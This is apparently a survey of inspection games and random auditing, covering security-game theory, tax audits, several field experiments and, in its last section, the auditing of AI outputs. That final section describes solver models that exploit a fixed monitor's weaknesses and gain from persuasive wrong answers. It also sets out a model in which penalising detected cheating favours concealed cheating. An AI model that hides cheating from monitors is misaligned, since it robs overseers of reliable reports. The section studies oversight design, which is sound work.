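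If everyone tells the truth, the inspector's average payoff at audit probability *q* is 2 − *q*/2. If everyone makes the high claim, it is *q*, including the penalties collected. Applicants tell the truth when *q* is above 0.25, so the inspector gets 1.87 at 0.26 and 1.8745 at 0.251. At exactly 0.25, low applicants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and Das and colleagues assume that they then do whatever is worst for the inspector. They all lie, and the payoff falls to 0.25. Above 0.25, the inspector can always gain by lowering the probability slightly, so there is no exact optimum.

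Strong Stackelberg equilibrium avoids this problem by assuming that when the inspected party is indifferent between options, it picks the one the inspector prefers. Under the more cautious assumption that it picks the one worst for the inspector, the inspector can still get as close to 1.875 as it likes, but it should not audit at exactly the threshold.

Near-optimal probabilities are also quick to find. Das and colleagues prove that people entitled to less than some level will all make the most attractive false claim, while people entitled to more will tell the truth. The inspector only has to choose that level and the false claim that people below it should make. With 100 possible claims, this leaves about 10,000 plans to compare.

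The inspector may do best by allowing some lying. In the example, making everyone honest saves the inspector 4 for each low applicant but costs about 0.25 in audits for each high applicant. If fewer than about 6 percent of applicants are entitled only to the low payment, the inspector does better to audit nobody and pay everyone 2. In simulations with three types of applicant, an inspector who maximized its own payoff enforced honesty in more cases than one who maximized everyone's combined payoff.

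Because the inspector commits to its audit probabilities in advance, the penalty paradox doesn't arise, and harsher penalties never hurt the inspector.

### Waiting to see all the reports

An inspector could instead wait until all the claims are in, and audit more if an unusual number of people have made the high claim. Das and colleagues prove that this doesn't help the inspector when audits have a fixed price and two conditions hold. First, the population must be so large that no single applicant can noticeably change the mix of claims. Second, from one claim to the next, the penalty must not rise by a larger percentage than the payment does. A penalty equal to the payment plus a fixed fee meets the second condition.

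Applicants respond only to the audit probabilities they end up facing, so an inspector who adapts to the claims could have announced the resulting probabilities from the start with the same effect. This equivalence can fail when penalties rise faster than payments.

A limited number of audits creates a different problem, because the probability of an audit then depends on how many people make the same claim. Suppose the inspector can make 20 audits and there are 100 applicants, half entitled to the high payment and half to the low one. If everyone is honest, the inspector can audit 40 percent of the 50 high claims, far more than it needs to deter lying. But if everyone claims the high payment, it can audit only 20 percent, which is below the threshold, so those who are lying have no reason to stop.

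Das and colleagues show that with 25 audits or fewer, no audit rule can prevent this outcome. With more than 25, the inspector can promise to audit over a quarter of high claims, even if every applicant makes a high claim. Applicants who believe the promise tell the truth, and the inspector then carries out only about 13 audits. It still needs the capacity for about twice that many.

*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies an inspector who divides a good among people who all want as much of it as possible, and who can audit only some of them. In the best scheme, everyone whose report exceeds a cutoff enters a pool for random audits. The inspector also changes how much it gives out, so that people gain less by lying.

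All of these models assume that an audit always reveals the truth. Das and colleagues leave unreliable audits and small populations for future work.

### Choosing the punishment as well

An organization that audits its own staff usually sets the punishments too. An **audit game** is a Stackelberg security game in which the inspector chooses a level of punishment as well as the audit probabilities. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without a good reason. A harsher policy hurts the hospital even if it never punishes anyone, because a fearful workplace is less productive.

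In the game with A, B and C, a higher penalty can replace extra checks. With one check and a penalty of 5, the violator still expected to gain 2.08, and removing that gain took about 1.59 checks. The inspector could instead keep to one check and raise the penalty to about 11.8. If each extra point of penalty costs the inspector 0.1, the increase costs about 0.68. Raising the penalty is then the better choice if the extra 0.59 of a check would cost more than 0.68.

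The inspector can calculate the best audit probabilities for any given penalty with standard methods, but finding the best penalty as well is harder. The inspector's payoff may rise, fall and rise again as the penalty increases, so a search that simply moves toward higher payoffs can stop before reaching the best penalty. Blocki and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that gets as close to the optimum as the inspector wants. It relies on the fact that, at the optimum, each target the violator doesn't choose is either just as attractive as the chosen one or never audited.

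*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extended the model to several auditors who can each check only certain targets. A manager, for example, may be able to audit only direct reports. If that manager has time for one audit and nobody else can audit the team, the audit probabilities for the team add up to at most 1, however many auditors are free elsewhere. The paper also lets the inspector set a different punishment for each target.

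Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit rule, like a method of encryption, should work even if everyone knows it. Many organizations instead rank suspicious events by importance, in an order that is known or easy to guess.

### Why a fixed priority order fails

Security software produces far more alerts than people can investigate. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (2017) describes intrusion detection systems in company networks as notorious for this. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, by Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, considers alerts about insiders as well as outside attackers. In *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), Yan, Li and colleagues counted about 1.8 million accesses to patient records and more than 30,000 resulting alerts each workday at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

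Yan and colleagues call it inadequate to start by investigating the types of alert that could do the most harm, for the same reason that always checking A failed.

Suppose a hospital can investigate 100 alerts a day. It gets 100 a day about staff who open the records of famous patients, and 400 about staff who open the records of colleagues. A snooper gains 10 from a famous patient's record and 2 from a colleague's, and loses 40 if caught. If the hospital always investigates the alerts about famous patients first, it never reaches the others, and staff can open colleagues' records without risk.

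But the hospital has more than enough capacity to deter both. Deterrence requires an audit probability of 0.2 for famous patients and about 0.05 for colleagues, or roughly 20 checks a day on each. If the hospital caps famous patients at 50 checks and uses the other 50 on colleagues, the audit probabilities are 0.5 and 0.125. This works as long as the hospital picks alerts at random within each type, so that nobody can tell which ones it will skip.

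The number of alerts varies from day to day, and on a busy day the types at the end of the order may get no checks. Yan and colleagues therefore combine a cap for each type with an order drawn at random each time. An alert's audit probability is the average share of alerts of its type that the inspector checks. Finding the best policy is computationally hard even if the order is fixed, so they use an approximate method. On six weeks of Vanderbilt's records and a set of 1,000 credit card applications, this method did significantly better than methods that ignored the violator's response.

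The comparison depends on violators behaving as the model predicts, because the records don't show how real snoopers would have responded to each policy. Yan and colleagues also assume that violators can't alter the usual flow of alerts. A violator who could set off hundreds of harmless alerts of one type would make auditors much less likely to check any particular alert of that type.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) points out that earlier models, including those with caps, were also limited because they had the inspector choose its priorities before seeing how many alerts arrived. The paper uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to find a policy that responds to alerts as they come in.

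### What a score cannot reveal

Random audits also measure the extent of violations. Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 returns. A computer gives 100 of them a high risk score, and these understate the tax owed by an average of 500. The other 900 understate it by an average of 50. The total missing tax, which the office doesn't know, is 50,000 + 45,000 = 95,000.

If the office uses all 50 audits on high-scoring returns, it will find about 25,000 but learn nothing about the 45,000 missing from the rest. Nearly every audit will find something, so the score will appear to work well, and retraining it on these audits will add information only about the kind of return that already scores high.

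Now suppose the office audits 40 of the high-scoring returns and 10 of the others, drawn at random within each group. The audit probabilities are 0.4 and 1/90. The office can estimate the total with the correction used by the inspector who learned only from the items it checked, which divides each finding by its audit probability:

estimated total = sum of (amount found/audit probability)

On average, the 40 audits find 20,000, which counts as 20,000/0.4 = 50,000, and the 10 audits find 500, which counts as 500 × 90 = 45,000. Statisticians call this weighted sum the **Horvitz–Thompson estimator**, after a 1952 paper. It is right on average because a return missing an amount *r* has probability *q* of entering the sum and counts as *r*/*q* when it does, so it contributes *r* on average.

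For returns with no chance of being audited, the office could only guess with a statistical model, and it would have no audits to test the guess against.

Measurement costs the office about 4,500 in this example, since the mixed audits find 20,500 instead of 25,000. The estimate can also be far off in any one year. If one of the 10 low-scoring returns audited is missing 5,000 and the others nothing, the office will put the group's total at 450,000 instead of 45,000. Raising the smallest audit probabilities reduces this risk, but takes more audits away from high-scoring returns.

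An audit probability high enough to measure cheating may be much too low to deter it. A 1 in 90 chance of being audited deters only people who would lose at least 89 times as much from getting caught as they would gain from cheating.

### Random audits of US tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used separate audits for these two purposes. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the system as it stood that year. The National Research Program chose about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups based on income and tax credits, and auditors went through each almost line by line. The IRS used the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which it had put at $441 billion. It also used them to train a scoring system that helped select ordinary audits, which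 were narrower and aimed to collect unpaid tax. The IRS did not use the results of ordinary audits to train the scoring system or to estimate how much income individuals misreported.

The random sample had been shrinking, and the IRS was under pressure to cut it further. Critics objected that random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong.

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the research program's returns from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew what an audit of each would find. Their algorithms chose 600 returns a year out of more than 10,000 and received the audit results a year later.

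The method they propose, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows:

1. Predict how much an audit of each return would find.
2. Turn the predictions into weights, with a setting for how strongly to favour high predictions.
3. Group returns with similar weights.
4. Draw a group at random, favouring groups with high weights, and then draw a return at random from that group. Repeat until the audit budget runs out.

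Because each return has a known audit probability, the agency can use the weighted estimator. The table compares this method with four others. Bias is the average error in the estimate of mean underpayment, and spread is the standard deviation of that estimate over repeated runs. The last column counts audits that found less than $200.

| Audits chosen | Basis of the estimate | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding almost nothing |
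|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions | model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions and some at random | model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions and some at random | random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | weighted estimator | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All at random | random audits | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

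Mixing in some randomness had little effect on the amount of tax found. The differences between the first four rows are within the margin of error, while purely random audits found less than a third as much tax. The methods that found more tax also tended to audit people with higher incomes.

The results support adaptive bin sampling less clearly as a measurement method. Its estimate was almost unbiased, but varied so much that it was typically off by about 25 percent. The model's estimate was typically off by about 19 percent when the algorithm chose only the highest predictions, and by about 10 percent when it added some random audits. An agency that wanted the closest estimate in a single year would have done best with the model and a few random audits.

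Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that they are unbiased. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out over several years, a bias can persist. An agency also can't tell how biased its model is without some random audits. The researchers could measure the bias only because all their data came from such audits.

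The experiment doesn't capture how taxpayers would respond to an audit rule, because they had filed their returns years before. This is partly why always auditing the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax. If the IRS adopted that rule, taxpayers would have an incentive to learn what lowers the prediction, and the returns with the most underreported tax might no longer have the highest predictions.

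## Field evidence on predictable and random inspection

To learn how people respond to an inspection rule, researchers have to observe them while the rule is in force. They also have to detect the violations that inspectors miss, which an agency's own records can't show. Economists have done this with satellite images, accident reports, people posing as buyers of illegal fish, and engineers who estimate what a finished road should have cost.

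### Pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, the tiny particles of dust and soot in outdoor air, and uses readings from more than 1,200 sites to decide which counties comply. Most monitors draw air through a filter that someone has to collect and take to a laboratory. In 1993, the EPA estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. Many sites therefore run one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates before the year begins.

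Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to look at the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much particles in the air dim sunlight. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013 around 1,193 sites on the one-day-in-six schedule. Since hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, this comparison comes close to an experiment. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

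Zou found no such gap around sites that ran every day, or around monitors that mostly follow the same calendar but measure toxic pollutants with no legal limit to enforce. When 490 of the one-day-in-six sites closed, the 2.1 percent gap around them disappeared.

A gap of 1.6 percent is small. If ground-level pollution follows the satellite's pattern, a yearly average taken only from monitored days would be about 1.3 percent too low. But the gap was largest when counties were most at risk of breaking the rules. It was over 7 percent when the previous month's average had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when a county's air had recently been clean.

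It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA penalizes counties rather than individual factories, and factories seldom know the previous month's readings, so Zou suspected local governments. Many issue warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. They were 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. This affected only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, too few to explain much of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products, which typically run at about 60 percent of capacity and can more easily put off a day's production. Zou did not observe any factory doing so.

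After a site closed, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on the others. The monitoring schedule had apparently produced some real compliance, but only on monitored days. This doesn't seem to be the behavior in Dresher's game, where violators move a violation to a safer period.

No site in the study used a random schedule, so the results can't show how much randomizing would help. Zou notes that random schedules would be hard to arrange, because crews need notice to handle the filters and a local government that knew the dates might pass them on. Monitoring more often may be easier. At sites that monitored one day in three, the gap was under 0.3 percent and could have been due to chance. But the EPA tends to monitor more often where pollution is worse, so these sites may differ in other ways. Zou also found signs of gaming at those far from a daily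 monitor. Mitchell Williams' *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*, a law firm's summary of a report by the EPA's inspector general, describes sites on predictable cycles of 3, 6 or 12 days.

Neither remedy works if the people who run a monitor can switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors stop recording on days when local governments have issued pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on those days. They also examined more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. A 2026 paper on China, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examines cities that give contracts to the firms operating their pollution monitors, and finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time the contracts are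 signed.

### Fixed and rotating checkpoints

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan had almost never tested drivers for alcohol before 2010. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when the police began testing in 2010 and 2011, under different checking rules that researchers assigned at random.

Each station's chief first ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then assigned 75 stations to hold checkpoints only at the best place, as far as possible, and 72 to rotate among all three on random days. Another 76 stations held no crackdown. Checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 in the evening, one to three times a week, for one to three months. The fixed stations came close to following the value-of-information rule, since they checked where they expected to catch the most people.

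The table compares the treated stations with those that had no crackdown, over the crackdown and the 90 days after it.

| Checkpoints | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −8% | −22% |
| Rotating | −35% | −36% |

Neither figure for the fixed stations is distinguishable from zero. The evidence for rotating checkpoints is much stronger for accidents than for deaths. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed about 1 percent of the time for accidents and about half the time for deaths. A typical station's area had only about one nighttime death every two months. The paper's abstract says that rotating checkpoints cut accidents by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent, but the main text gives those figures as averages for all treated stations.

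Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. The police caught an average of about 1.3 drunk drivers per checkpoint, counting cars and motorcycles. At fixed stations, the average fell by about 0.1 with each week of checking, while at rotating stations it hardly changed. The accident records give little support for the idea that fewer people were driving drunk, which a police chief might have concluded from the falling catch alone.

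It is less clear where the drunk drivers went. In the week after the crackdown, stations were supposed to hold one last checkpoint at the second-best place in their area, but only about 60 percent did. Stations that had rotated their checkpoints caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers there than stations without a crackdown. Stations with fixed checkpoints caught 32 percent fewer, though this estimate is imprecise. If drivers had simply moved to the second road to avoid the fixed checkpoints, those stations should have caught more.

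Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which drivers who meet a checkpoint on one road become more cautious about others. On this account, drivers already thought the second road was risky, so they avoided it. They thought the third road was much safer, tried it, and found no police. The displacement to the third road is an inference from the model, because the paper's traffic counts give no estimate for that road in the fixed areas.

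The checkpoints also seem to have deterred sober drivers. Drunk drivers made up only 2 or 3 percent of traffic on the checked roads, too few to account for the fall in traffic there. Some people may have been avoiding a fine for another offence, or just the delay.

The lower accident rate in the rotating areas lasted for the 90 days after checks ended, an example of residual deterrence. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of covering more roads. No station rotated among three roads on published dates, which might also have worked better than staying on a single road. The police also held only about 63 percent of the assigned checkpoints, so a full crackdown might have had different effects.

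### Predictable visits to fish markets

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In 2015, the government's fisheries agency let researchers decide how it would enforce the ban (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022, *Slippery Fish*). Vendors move around a circuit of outdoor markets during the week. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

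The researchers assigned 83 of 106 circuits to receive inspections. In 39 of these, inspectors came at the same times each week, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine. In the other 44, the researchers varied the days but kept the number of visits per week the same. They separately assigned 49 circuits to one visit a week and 34 to more than one. To measure illegal sales, they sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake, and collected about 900 observations.

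The table shows how much inspections lowered the share of stalls selling hake, compared with circuits that had neither inspections nor a publicity campaign about the ban.

| Inspections | Effect on stalls selling hake |
|---|---|
| Predictable | −6 percentage points |
| Unpredictable | −19 percentage points |
| More than once a week | −7 percentage points |
| Once a week | −16 percentage points |

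The evidence for a difference between predictable and unpredictable visits is fairly strong, since chance alone would produce one this large less than 4 percent of the time. The comparison with uninspected circuits is weaker, because there were only 23 of them and some had the publicity campaign. Hake sales also fell by 36 points in the comparison group that month, so inspections account for only part of the overall decline.

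Predictable visits left some markets uncovered, as well as some days. A vendor who sells in one market on Mondays and another on Thursdays can treat the Thursday market as safe if inspectors come only on Mondays. Consistent with this, in the second half of the month the same vendors sold more hake at markets and on weekdays that hadn't brought them an inspection. Vendors who had met inspectors on different days in different markets cut their sales by 9 points more than vendors who had always met them at the same market on the same day. This part of the evidence isn't experimental, because the agency chose which markets to visit within each circuit.

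Unpredictable visits cost more because inspectors have to be available for longer. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model also contains an exception like Lazear's, in which an agency with too few inspectors to deter sales in two markets does better in the long run by concentrating on one.

### What frequent visits taught the vendors

Vendors learned how inspectors searched as well as when they came. Some kept hake in a cooler behind their price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and said it was from August, before the ban. The law made no exception for frozen hake, but inspectors were much less likely to fine people for selling it.

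Most of the hake sold as "frozen" was probably fresh. Vendors sold more of it later in September, when fish from August would have been harder to keep, and stalls without a freezer were at least as likely to offer it. Many vendors assured the undercover shoppers that it was fresh.

After inspections began, about 7 percent of stalls in inspected circuits sold frozen hake and 3 percent sold hake they kept hidden. The shoppers found neither practice in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were hiding or freezing it, and after four visits almost all of them were.

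These tricks change the estimated effect of inspections. Inspections reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 18 percentage points. When the researchers included hidden and frozen fish, the reduction was 13 points and not distinguishable from zero. An agency that relied on what its inspectors could see would have overestimated its success.

A visit therefore makes a vendor think another visit is more likely, but it also shows the vendor what inspectors overlook. As with any unreliable check, the more violations inspectors miss, the more often they have to visit to deter the vendor.

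Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that more frequent visits backfired, and that an agency may do better to visit less often even when visits are cheap. The evidence is weak. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between frequent and infrequent visits 28 percent of the time, and the researchers did not specify their tests of learning in advance. In their own simulations, frequent visits do worse only for a time, and do better again once vendors have learned all they can. The agency could also try to close the loophole, for example by fining people for frozen hake.

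The publicity campaign used letters, flyers and posters to ask consumers not to buy hake in September. It reduced sales by about 13 percentage points, whether or not the researchers counted hidden and frozen fish. Vendors who faced only the campaign did not start hiding hake or selling it as frozen. The government later chose to expand the campaign.

The experiment covered one month and recorded whether a stall sold hake, but not how much. Some forms of adaptation take longer. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite an earlier scheme to monitor nurses that worked at first but had no effect after 18 months, because health officials had found ways to undermine it.

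### Announcing that every project will be audited

Predictability does no harm if inspection covers everything. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Randomly chosen villages learned that the probability of a government audit had risen from 4 percent to 100 percent. Independent engineers estimated the quantities and prices of everything that went into each road, and Olken compared their estimates with the villages' reported spending to measure missing money in every village, audited or not.

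The announcement reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, more than enough to justify the cost of the audits. Olken also encouraged villagers to take part in monitoring, but this had little effect on average. An earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that the encouragement reduced only missing wages.

In this simple form of commitment, officials knew the audit probability before they spent the money. No project was exempt, so they could not gain by predicting which projects the auditors would choose.

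Few inspectors can audit every project, and Olken's experiment doesn't show how much a lower audit probability would achieve, because it compared only 4 and 100 percent. If officials respond in proportion to the probability, raising it from 4 to 30 percent would reduce missing spending by only about 2 percentage points. If most officials are instead deterred once the probability reaches about 25 percent, the same increase might achieve nearly the full 8-point reduction with less than a third of the audits.

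### The value of inspectors' judgement

The most direct evidence against random inspection comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator, which normally decides for itself which industrial plants to inspect. The sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL's summary of the project, which has the same title. When the researchers doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, compliance rose only slightly.

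The regulator's usual visits were far from random. Half the plants received fewer than one a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator and the plants behave, then simulated other ways of assigning visits. Visits that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones.

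Random visits did worse largely because the regulator mainly punished extreme polluters, and random visits seldom reached them. In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group. A visit does little to deter a moderate polluter if the regulator is unlikely to act on the findings.

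Yet the researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution. Both findings can be true, because even rough local knowledge is valuable when a few plants cause most of the harm. Suppose 10 plants in 100 are extreme polluters, and a visit reduces pollution by 30 units at one of these and by 2 units anywhere else. A random visit reduces pollution by 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 units on average. An inspector who picks an extreme polluter 44 percent of the time is wrong on most visits, but still reduces pollution by about 14.3 units per visit, roughly three times as much.

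This is a strong argument against replacing inspectors' judgement with a uniform lottery, which the theory doesn't recommend anyway. An inspector in Gujarat could audit the plants that look dirtiest with high probability and the rest with low probability, as with items A, B and C.

Choosing plants by judgement also doesn't make the visits predictable. A plant that expects ten inspections a year may have no idea when the next will come, and the regulator may know more about the plant than its managers realize. The Gujarat experiment compared well-targeted visits with badly targeted ones, whereas the experiments in Chile and Rajasthan compared predictable visits with unpredictable ones.

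Some random visits would also help the regulator find where its judgement is wrong, as random research audits do for tax offices' risk scores. In the example with 100 plants, making one visit in five random would lower the average reduction per visit from 14.3 to 12.4 units, about 13 percent. This would be worthwhile if what the regulator learned improved its other visits enough to make up for the loss.

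The experiment doesn't show whether it would. The factor of three comes from a simulation, which depends on the researchers' model of how plants respond. But the regulator was already choosing plants in its usual way before the experiment, so the plants had some chance to adapt. Its visits still achieved more than random ones, so any exploitation of its habits evidently didn't cancel out the value of its knowledge.

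### From results to audit probabilities

The experiments in Rajasthan and Chile are good evidence that people learn where or when inspectors come, often within weeks, and that fixed checks lose much of their effect as a result. The evidence that violations move to unguarded places is less direct. In Indonesia, announcing an audit probability of 100 percent reduced theft from projects that would otherwise have had little chance of an audit. None of these experiments tested enough audit probabilities to find the best one.

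Banerjee and colleagues tried to fill this gap by simulation. They gave the police 20 checkpoints to use over up to 120 days and looked for the best crackdown length and the best share of checkpoints to put on the main road, splitting the rest evenly between the other two roads.

| Drivers' beliefs about checks | Crackdown announced | Best length | Share on main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
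| As estimated from the experiment | no | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated from the experiment | yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct on average | no | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct on average | yes | over 22 days | 5–95% | 100% |

The best share of checkpoints to put on the main road rises from 40 to 90 percent when only the drivers' beliefs change. In the experiment, drivers were used to crackdowns that ended within days and thought the third road was fairly safe, and it took time for the police to change those beliefs. Drivers who already know what a crackdown involves need only see that one has begun, and they will see this soonest on the busiest road. Even then, the police should keep some checkpoints on the other roads, or drivers will switch to those roads.

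These percentages are too uncertain to use as a plan. The best share for the less crime-prone roads was 50 percent in a summary that Banerjee (2017) filed with a trial registry and 60 percent in the later paper. The model's estimate of how much drivers dislike meeting a checkpoint is also barely larger than its standard error. A fall of 97 or 100 percent depends on beliefs that no driver in the experiment held.

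Security games also assume a different kind of opponent from the people in these studies. Drivers and fish vendors learned mostly from their own encounters with inspectors and had no reason to study the rule in advance or look for its weakest point, as someone planning an attack might. If ordinary people can find a gap in a few weeks, a determined opponent can probably find it sooner, so the losses from predictable checks could be larger than these experiments suggest. The deterrent effects could be smaller, because a fine that worries a fish vendor may not deter an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

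## Auditing AI outputs on a limited budget

A company that uses an AI model to write code or answer customers can review only a small share of what the model produces. The inspector may be an employee or a second model. The violator may be the model, the firm that runs it, or someone who tampers with its training data. Most of the theory of inspection games still applies, but a model cannot be fined, and its developer can retrain it, copy it or erase its memory.

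### A model that answers and a model that audits

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets up an inspection game between two models in training. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to check each answer. A bad answer might be persuasive but wrong. In the paper, a reward counts as an incentive if training on it makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

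The solver's payoff is *A* if no audit finds a fault and a lower amount, *M*, if one does. A bad answer adds Ω to this payoff whether or not an audit catches it, because earlier training may have favoured plausible guesses over admissions of doubt. Each audit reduces the auditor's payoff by *c*. Catching a bad answer adds *K*, and auditing a good one subtracts *F*.

| | Good answer | Bad answer |
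|---|---|---|
| **Auditor checks** | solver *A*, auditor −*c* − *F* | solver *M* + Ω, auditor *K* − *c* |
| **Auditor does not check** | solver *A*, auditor 0 | solver *A* + Ω, auditor 0 |

If Ω is positive but smaller than *A* − *M*, and *K* is larger than *c*, the only equilibrium is mixed:

audit probability = Ω/(*A* − *M*)

probability of a good answer = (*K* − *c*)/(*K* + *F*)

The audit probability has the same formula as the deterrence threshold, written with different symbols. With Ω = 1, *A* − *M* = 5, *K* = 10, *c* = 1 and *F* = 2, the auditor checks one answer in five, and three answers in four are good. Doubling *A* − *M* halves the audit rate but doesn't improve the answers, which is the penalty paradox. Doubling *K* raises the share of good answers to 86 percent. Keeping *K* at 10 and raising *F* to 5, to discourage needless audits, lowers the share to 60 percent.

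A designer who can set all these rewards can put the equilibrium almost anywhere, but training won't necessarily bring the two models to it. While the solver answers well, the auditor learns to stop checking, and bad answers then start to earn the solver more reward than good ones. The user wants good answers and no audits, but no fixed set of rewards makes that an equilibrium as long as Ω is positive. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. Models adjust gradually, so a program that keeps revising the rewards may be able to hold them near the point the user wants.

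A developer could also set a fixed audit rate in software and train the auditor only to find faults. This would commit the developer to that rate, and at a rate of 0.21 the solver in the example would do better to answer well, no matter how little the auditor earned. Agarwal and colleagues train the auditor because a solver can learn the weaknesses of a fixed monitor. That is a good reason to keep improving how the auditor checks answers, but it doesn't justify letting the audit rate drift.

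### The coding experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested adaptive rewards on Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small open model, which played both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or declined. The auditor read the program and either let it pass or wrote a single test meant to expose a bug. The benchmark's own tests then determined whether the program was correct.

An outer program chose one of eight reward tables, trained the solver and then the auditor under it, measured the results on fresh problems, and chose again. It gave a score of 1 for a correct program that passed unchallenged, 0.5 for a caught bug, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed bug.

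The next table gives wrong programs as a share of all attempts and refusals on held-out problems, which the paper calls the hallucination rate.

| Training | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Adaptive rewards, at the start | 61.9% |
| Adaptive rewards, at the end | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, detailed table | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards, right or wrong only | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The adaptive method ended 52 percent below the best alternative. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, its rate was 56.75 percent, which is 32 percent lower than the 84 percent rate of the solver trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

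A solver can lower this rate by declining to answer, and on LiveCodeBench the version trained with an auditor declined much more often. It got a higher share of its attempts right than any other version but solved fewer problems overall than the right-or-wrong solver. By the paper's own scoring, it did worse than the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a balance between answering and declining that suited the training problems but not the new ones. Still, the version with an auditor did not decline almost everything, as a solver trained alone did when it was rewarded for declining.

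Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference may be luck. A bigger limitation for an inspector with a small audit budget is that the benchmark's tests revealed every bug during training, including those the auditor missed. The outer program could therefore always distinguish work with no bugs from work whose bugs the auditor had missed, which someone who reviews 2 percent of a model's real work can't do.

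### What a penalty is for a trained model

When an output fails review, a developer can block it, restrict or withdraw the model, or train the model to behave differently. Blocking the output removes whatever the model would have gained from it but does not change the model. Restriction and withdrawal deter a model only if it takes its future access into account, as fare dodgers can weigh a fine before they board. Training can work even on a model that does not anticipate consequences, because it changes the behaviour directly.

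*Blackwell Boundaries* models the loss of access. An agent gains *g* by breaking a protocol, and a principal reviews its tasks in blocks and restricts it, at a cost to the agent of *L*, if any task in the block shows a warning sign. If each task shows one with probability 0.4, the agent complies when

*g* ≤ δ^*n*(1 − 0.6^*n*)*L*

Here *n* is the number of tasks in a block and δ is the agent's discount factor. With δ = 0.9, reviewing one task at a time deters gains of up to 0.36*L*, compared with 0.57*L* for blocks of three and 0.51*L* for blocks of six. Longer blocks catch more, but they also delay the restriction. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) treats these conditions as specific to this protocol.

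Mentioning a penalty or reward in a prompt may do nothing. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two models on 60 tasks and found that incentive wording had no detectable effect on success. But changing the resources the models received raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. This is weak evidence about incentives, since models with more computing power may be more capable, and the experiment measured success rather than rule-breaking.

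A training penalty has a different weakness. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) treats training as selection, in which behaviours that earn more than average become more common, so a penalty for detected cheating favours whatever the monitor detects least. In this model, a correct result earns 1, and cheating loses that reward whenever the monitor detects it. Suppose honest work subtracts 0.3 from the payoff, cheating subtracts 0.05, and concealing the cheating subtracts another 0.05. The monitor detects 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of concealed cheating.

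| Behaviour | Payoff before the penalty | Payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Giving up on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 |

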